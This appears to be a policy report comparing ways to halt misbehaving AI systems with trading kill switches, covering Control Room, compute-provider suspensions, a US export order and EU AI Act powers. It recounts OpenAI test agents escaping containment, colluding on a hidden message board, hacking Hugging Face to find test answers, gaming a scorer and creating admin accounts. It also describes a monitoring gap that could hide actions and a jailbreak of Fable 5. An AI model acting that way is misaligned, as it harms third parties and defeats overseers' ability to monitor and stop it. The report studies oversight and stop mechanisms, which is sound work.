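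## What AI developers can stop, and what they stopped in 2026

The developer of a misbehaving AI system is in much the same position as a trading firm with a faulty program. The developer usually runs the system on computers it owns or rents, so it has the most direct stop authority, meaning the practical ability and legal right to halt the system. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both used that authority in 2026, though sometimes they acted late.

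### From one agent to a whole model

An AI model consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. An agent is a running copy of the model that works on a task by itself, often with tools such as a web browser. Thousands of agents can run from one model at once, so a developer can choose how much to stop.

| What the developer stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|
| One agent | The model's other agents, and anything the agent has set up elsewhere |
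| One customer's access | The model, for everyone else |
| A tool, such as internet access | The agent, which may look for another way to do its task |
| A planned release | The model inside the company, and older models on sale |
| A training run | Finished models, and saved copies of the one in training |
| All use of a model | Copies outside the developer's control |

The narrowest stops are often automatic. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), software checks the reasoning and actions of Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, and halts a task that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that reaches the model through another company's software stops without that option. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

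Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, had a similar problem in July 2026 while investigating an attack on its systems. It asked commercial models to analyse the attacker's activity, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

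The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to copy. It can take down the download page, but existing copies will still work. Nobody could have switched off GLM-5.2 while Hugging Face was using it, and nobody could switch it off for an attacker either. A developer therefore has to decide, before it publishes the weights, whether it wants to be able to stop the model.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

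The attackers were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had turned off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

The table gives the main dates in UTC. Most come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The times of the first and last actions against Hugging Face come from the company's own timeline, as described in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

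| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to ExploitGym, and on-call responders advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
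| 9 July, 02:28 | First action against Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
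| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems six days before an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause. Like an exchange that disconnects a faulty firm, Hugging Face could protect only itself, and the agents carried on inside OpenAI's network. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops, they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

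Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. The closest parallel at Knight is the 97 e-mails that nobody followed up, although OpenAI's staff did investigate the warning on 27 June, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Their problem was that they had no clear rule on when to stop.

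The restart on 7 July was also a mistake. OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about, but the leaders handling the incident did not realise that agents were cooperating through the message board. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Stopping the agents did not undo what they had done, just as cancelling Knight's orders would not have removed its position. OpenAI had to delete 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, including one account that lasted more than seven hours after staff began stopping the runs. Hugging Face had to rebuild computers and replace stolen credentials.

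METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' behaviour and counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Stopping the agents early would have prevented nearly all of the damage.

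Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, according to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their work therefore provides little evidence of how quickly OpenAI responded on 19 July, and the times in the table for that day come from OpenAI itself.

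OpenAI agents took over a German website for programmers in the spring and used it as a forum, but this became known only in September, according to CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026).

### Two training pauses

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited and secure way of running code and reviewed the remaining work case by case.

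On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider stop, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

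Part of this delay was unrelated to the attack. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Those rules required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI found the risk through its own tests and acted before Astra had caused any known harm.

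The second pause began after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring caught it, and the company stopped the run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed hours before the pause became public on 25 September. The configuration error fits the timing better, because OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

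TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in its headline that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI's later statement gives this some support, since it listed improvements to the company's shutdown systems among the work done before restarting.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environment. They found several ways out, including to the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that none of the routes let agents easily reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

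Training then resumed without internet access, so OpenAI replaced a broad stop with a narrower one. But METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards on its public products, but the two organisations had not checked this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The weakness is serious if the monitor triggers the stop, because a hidden action would never trigger it.

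### A shelved release and Anthropic's stops

In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because the model had done worse in safety tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) attributes this to the Wall Street Journal. In November OpenAI described the decision as a postponement to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the GPT-6.1 reports.

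Stopping a release protects customers, but the company can still use the model internally. The research model behind the July attack was never going to be released, so a rule that covered only releases would not have applied to it.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

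These stops were narrower than OpenAI's. They affected certain tests and training tasks, while other training continued. Pausing the risky part may be enough if the company can tell which part that is. In July OpenAI could not easily have done so, because agents in separate tests were passing information to one another.

Anthropic later delayed a stage of pre-training, the first phase of a model's training, to strengthen security. It also paused some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). As of 24 November, neither company had announced a general halt to releases.

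A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, which gives it a reason to keep the pause short. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to go beyond a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. That level would be hard to measure because each company tests its models on different data.

### How fast a developer can stop now

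After the July attack, OpenAI set a rule that staff who receive one of its most serious alerts should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying, so a stop could still take an hour. European rules give a trading firm's monitoring system five seconds to raise an alert.

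OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the company knew what it was looking for when it ran the check. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

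In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a kill switch for its research. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how it works:

1. Each research job receives an identifier.
2. Before the model produces an answer, the software running it asks Control Room for permission.
3. If staff or a monitor have stopped that job, Control Room refuses.

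The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores earlier permissions and briefly reuses them. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again. This is the safer choice, and the opposite of what Citigroup's order system did when it could not calculate a basket's value. OpenAI had applied this blocking to its most advanced research first and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

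According to CNews, The Register asked how much damage an agent could do in 35 seconds and how quickly monitoring would detect a problem. The second question matters more, because if detection and a staff decision take an hour, 35 seconds is about 1% of the delay. OpenAI is trying to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but it would gain more by letting the monitor stop jobs without waiting for a person, which Control Room allows.

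Control Room can only stop jobs that request its permission. OpenAI says it constantly checks for models running outside the system. These checks are important because in July, after locking down the research model's family, OpenAI took six days to find and shut down one more version.

### What obliges a developer to be able to stop

Developers' own safety frameworks contain the clearest promises to stop. OpenAI's rules required it to slow work on Astra, but a company can rewrite its framework. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it weakened that promise, saying it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor.

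California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes such promises harder to ignore. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and not following it can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. They must also report serious incidents to the state. But the law doesn't require the framework to include a kill switch or a promise to pause. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called for requiring companies to monitor their most advanced models during training and testing. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates the largest developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

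The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a stop button. Under Article 14, a developer must design a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt. This requirement was originally set to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review.

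Even then, Article 14 will mainly help the organisation using the system, such as an employer that wants to switch off its hiring software. It does not require the developer to be able to stop every copy of the underlying model. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would not have covered the ExploitGym runs.

California nearly went further in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. It would have required developers, before training a very large model, to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and all use of the model, and of any versions derived from it, that the developer controlled. The limit to what the developer controlled was sensible, because nobody can shut down published weights that others have copied. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

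The full-shutdown clause was the closest match to Article 12 of RTS 6, which requires European trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their open orders immediately. OpenAI could not have met such a duty in July, when it took ten days from the alert to shut down the last version it found. The task is easier for a trading firm in one respect, because every venue can tell it which of its orders are still open. An AI developer needs an equally complete list of where its models are running, and no AI law now in force in the EU or California clearly requires it to keep one.

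## Who can stop an AI system from outside the developer

If an AI developer can't or won't stop a misbehaving system, the owner of any computers it rents can switch them off, or a government can order it to withdraw the model. Many developers rent at least some of their computers, and the large ones sell in countries whose governments can restrict them. Computer owners and governments can act without the developer's agreement, but they know much less than the developer about what its models are doing.

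### What a compute provider can see

A compute provider rents out the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the largest. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers know about their customers and how they could use that knowledge to enforce rules on AI.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
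|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, internet address | Yes, though a customer can fake much of it |
| Billing records | Type of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter them |
| Data on a group of computers | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, though a customer could disguise some of it by running less efficiently |
| Data on each computer | How busy its chips are | At some providers |
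| Contents of the work | Code, training data | No |

A provider can use billing records to estimate how much computing a customer has done. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip averages 40% of its top speed of 10^15 operations a second. The total is about 10^25 operations, roughly the amount of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. The provider can probably also tell whether a large customer is training a model or running a finished one, since the two jobs use the chips in different ways.

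A compute provider cannot normally tell which model a customer is running or what the model is doing. Heim and colleagues found that providers could easily cut off a whole account, and often did. Providers could not yet cut off only one dangerous model without looking at the customer's code or data. An exchange has a similar problem when several trading desks share one identifier.

A compute provider would have been a poor judge of OpenAI's tests in July 2026, when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, because tests on rented computers would have looked much like any other AI work. A provider that knew about the attack could have ended it by suspending OpenAI's account, but the suspension would also have stopped whatever else OpenAI was running there.

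Providers have milder options, such as reducing the number of chips a customer can use or turning off one job. Confidential computing, in which hardware can prove facts about a job without revealing its contents, might eventually let them be more selective.

A model host offers its own customers access to a developer's model. Claude, for example, is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. A host can stop offering a model without reading anyone's code, because it knows which model it is selling. But its customers could switch to another host, just as Knight's router could have sent its orders to another exchange.

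### Suspensions and their costs

A provider's right to suspend a customer usually comes from their contract. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. That would be quick, but a provider can cut off the wrong customer.

Railway, which runs software for other companies, said that Google Cloud had wrongly suspended its account on 19 May 2026. Railway got its account back in nine minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*). The case didn't involve dangerous AI, but it shows that reversing a suspension doesn't immediately restore service. A provider that suspended customers automatically on weak evidence would cause many such outages.

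A government can also act against the provider itself. On 23 November 2026 the US put Megaspeed, a Singapore compute provider, on its Entity List over concerns that advanced chips might reach unauthorised users. Suppliers now need a licence to send Megaspeed anything covered by US export law. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. The listing could make it harder for Megaspeed to replace or add to its computers, but does not by itself switch off the ones it already has.

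The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes* describes what customers would lose if their service stopped. An online shop with a working copy of its chatbot at another provider could restore it within minutes. A company training a model might have to return to its last usable saved copy. If training stopped on day six and that copy was from day four, the company would lose two days of work. It would also need to find another provider with enough free chips, which could take longer than restoring the files.

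If a developer has a saved copy of its model, a provider that cuts off the developer by mistake does less harm. But a cut-off is also less effective against a dangerous model, because the developer can use the copy to continue elsewhere after a delay.

### Compute providers as checkpoints

Heim and colleagues want governments to give compute providers a formal role in enforcing AI rules, like the one banks have in preventing money laundering. Providers would verify who their large customers are, keep records of their computing and check those records against what the customers had told regulators. They could refuse computing power to a developer that lacked a required approval.

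The US had started in this direction with an October 2023 executive order, which called for providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A newer US rule makes some cloud providers screen their customers to restrict who can use advanced US chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy these chips have been renting them in Southeast Asia, often in Singapore or Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers now have 90 days to apply for an export licence and prove that they have no restricted customers. One executive complained that nobody knew how to apply. Because the rule only checks who rents the chips, a permitted customer with a dangerous model would pass.

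The chip maker Nvidia may also be trying to control who can rent its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* cites a report claiming that the company had told cloud providers to lease its chips only to customers it approved. Nvidia denied pausing the initiative.

Privacy is one objection to making computing providers check their customers. A provider that reads code and training data could stop a dangerous model more precisely, but it would see its customers' most valuable secrets. US trading firms objected to Regulation AT for the same reason. Heim and colleagues would limit most checks to data that providers already hold, apply them only to customers that use very large amounts of computing, and rely on spot checks where the risk is low. This seems a reasonable compromise for enforcing a limit on the size of a training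 run, but it would do little to catch a model that was trained within the limit and misbehaves.

A developer could also split its work among several providers so that none of them saw all of it. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers report in a standard form, so that regulators can add up the reports. Exchanges have the same problem when a firm trades on several of them, and DTCC has proposed a similar solution.

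Providers may also have the wrong incentives. Ayub (2026) points out in *Anthropic's shock suspension of new AI tools is a wake-up call* that Google both invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Google's Gemini models also compete with Claude, so cutting Anthropic off might help Google's models but would hurt its investment. Amazon is in a similar position. Companies such as Google and Meta also run their own models in their own data centres, where no outside provider can stop them. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover this internal use, but the company would then be checking itself.

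A compute provider also lacks a clearing firm's reason for caution. It earns more the longer its customer's model runs, and it may pay nothing if the model harms someone else. Legal duties would probably have to include some liability to make providers as careful as clearing firms.

### The US order of 12 June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could get a widely used model switched off within hours. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to selected organisations. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the US and on its own staff.

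Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It had done so by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Its other models stayed available.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The company had a large commercial interest in that argument, but the letter gave no details outsiders could use to test it.

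The government could act so fast because it used export controls. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department can avoid the usual public consultation by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security reported that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular advanced AI model.

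It isn't clear that export control law covers access to an AI model. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but never its weights, so it is debatable whether Anthropic has exported the model. An essay in Harvard Law Review noted that the Commerce Department's letter targeted the models themselves, while the department had previously said that potential access to technology did not count as releasing it. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

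On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised to let the government test future models before release, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

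Like Anthropic, a firm cut off by Nasdaq's 2014 kill switch had to explain why it was safe to resume, but the firm knew the rules in advance, while Anthropic had to negotiate its return without a published standard. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases if the process was set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. Such a process would probably have been slower, but it could have let the government act first in a real emergency and justify the stop within a few days.

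The order also restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them, so in principle the company could have kept them available to Americans. A similar order would have been a poor way to stop an unreleased model like the one behind the July attack.

The government can also get a developer to restrict a model by asking. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and delayed its full launch at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Requests don't always work. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

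### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has a clearer legal basis than the Commerce Department for stopping an AI model, but by late November 2026 it had not publicly used its strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its AI Office does this work, and it can increase the pressure in steps:

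1. It asks the developer for documents and other information.
2. If the answers are not enough, it evaluates the model itself.
3. It requires the developer to reduce the risk.
4. In extreme cases, it restricts the model, withdraws it from the market or recalls it.

The EU can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

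For ordinary products, a withdrawal stops further sales, and a recall also reaches the people who already have the product. The difference matters little for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, since the developer can cut off everyone in the EU at once. But if the Commission ordered a recall of an open-weight model, nobody could collect all the copies.

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

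On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), it was new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She also said that an investigation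 was possible, but that information requests always came first.

Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later urged EU leaders to make full use of the Commission's powers, including market removal and fines. Their letter, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), also asked the EU to develop ways to check developers' claims, for example about how much computing they use. Records from compute providers could help with such checks.

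The Commission's steps give a developer a chance to answer before it loses its market, a chance Anthropic barely had in June. But they are too slow to stop an attack in progress. The first information requests came six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and the Commission did not have these powers until August. Even the power to act immediately would have helped little during the attack, because no government knew which company to stop.

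### Stopping several developers at once

No public body appears to have a ready-made way to halt work at all the leading AI developers at once. To work like a market-wide circuit breaker, a coordinated pause would need an agreed measure, a trigger, someone to announce that the trigger had been reached, and a time to resume.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common limit on capability, but it still lacks the measure of capability it would need. A limit on the computing used in training would be easier to check and enforce because compute providers can estimate that amount. But it would track the danger less closely than a limit on capability, because a developer could stay under it and still make its model more capable with better methods or data.

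After the June order, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. That work could provide part of a trigger. If the companies agreed in advance what they would do at each score, the discovery of one jailbreak could prompt all of them to act. But the score would cover only jailbreaks, and the July attack did not need a jailbreak because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards itself.

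Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter to EU leaders supports. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which grew out of the global financial crisis and coordinates financial regulators but cannot order a halt in any market. A board on the same model could agree on common rules and share warnings, but national governments would still have to order any halt. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU is also renewing its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that the US midterm elections have weakened President Trump's resistance.

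The main argument against a pause is that it holds back only those who join it. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, that open models may lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months. If the leading companies stopped for a year, others might catch up, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Developers might also move their work to countries outside the agreement.

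A pause would also delay useful work. Breeden noted that the models that help attackers find software flaws also help defenders repair them. Governments have reasons to keep a pause short, too. When Lutnick announced the return of Fable 5, he said the government's work with Anthropic had strengthened American leadership in AI.

These objections are strong against a long pause but much weaker against a short one with a specific purpose. If every leading developer had joined OpenAI's 11-day pause and run the same escape tests, none would have fallen behind the others, and open-weight developers would have gained less than two weeks on them.

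### Faulty AI models in financial markets

Breeden's speech also considered trading by AI agents. She said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents responded the same way to an event, they could worsen a fall in prices.

The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to find out which features of agents lead them to act as a herd. Breeden said this work could also explore "whether guardrails are needed, analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She raised this only as a question for research, although Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* made it sound closer to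 a plan.

A market-wide halt would work even if nobody knew which firms used the faulty model. A kill switch for one model could act earlier and let other firms keep trading, but someone would have to know which orders depended on that model.

An exchange would currently find it difficult to stop every trading program that relies on a faulty AI model. Suppose ten firms run different trading programs that use the same rented model, and a fault in the model makes all ten sell. The exchange sees orders from ten separate firms. European rules require each firm to know which algorithm produced an order, but its records need not name the AI model behind the algorithm. Regulators could close this gap by requiring firms to record the model and its version, and to tell the exchange when asked.

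The model's developer could stop all ten programs at once by switching the model off, but doing so would also cut off hospitals, shops and its other users. The trading firms would still hold their positions but would lose the programs that managed them. The June order reached Anthropic 81 minutes after US share trading had closed for the weekend. If it had come at 11 a.m. and taken effect at once, a firm that relied on Fable 5 to trade would have had to replace it while the market was open. A trading firm that rents its model therefore needs a way to manage its positions without that model.

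### Market layers and their AI counterparts

AI has nothing comparable to peak net notional exposure, the dollar measure of a firm's positions on an exchange. That measure works because a larger position generally means a larger possible loss, whichever stocks the firm holds. Computing power measures an AI system's size, but a small group of agents with stolen passwords can do more harm than a large group without them. A closer equivalent might count the outside computers, accounts and credentials that a developer's agents can reach. The developer would have to do the counting, but in July OpenAI's agents gained access that the company did not know about.

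No one in AI can see across the whole market as a clearing house can, either. A compute provider sees only its own customers, a host sees only the use of models it sells, and regulators mostly learn of incidents from developers or the press. An AI incident office could receive warnings from all of them as incidents happened, and might have connected Hugging Face's attackers to OpenAI before 20 July. But it would have to handle confidential information from competing companies, and someone would still need the power to act on a warning.

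The table sets each market layer beside its nearest AI counterpart.

| Market layer | Nearest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and release rules | Developers' safety tests, and the outside testing the AI Act requires for very capable models | Testing an AI model can itself cause harm, as it did in July 2026 |
| Pre-trade checks | Filters on requests, and software that halts an agent's task | A filter must judge what a request means, while most order checks compare numbers |
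| Firm's kill switch | A developer's shutdown system, such as OpenAI's Control Room | EU trading firms must be able to cancel all their orders immediately, but no clear equivalent duty covers AI developers |
| Exchange cuts off one firm | Compute provider or model host suspends a customer | The compute provider cannot normally see what the customer's model is doing |
| Peak net notional exposure | None | Computing power shows a system's size but not the harm it could do |
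| Clearing house's view across venues | None | Regulators mostly learn of incidents afterwards |
| Price bands on one stock | None | Developers and governments can restrict one model, but no shared measure triggers this automatically |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | None, only proposals for a coordinated pause | Developers have no agreed trigger or restart time |
| Cancelling trades | None for most harm, though victims can replace stolen credentials | Nobody can take back stolen data or copied weights |
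| Regulator restricts a firm | US export controls and the European Commission's powers | The US acted within hours without a published standard, and the Commission has a set procedure but had used only its first step by late November 2026 |
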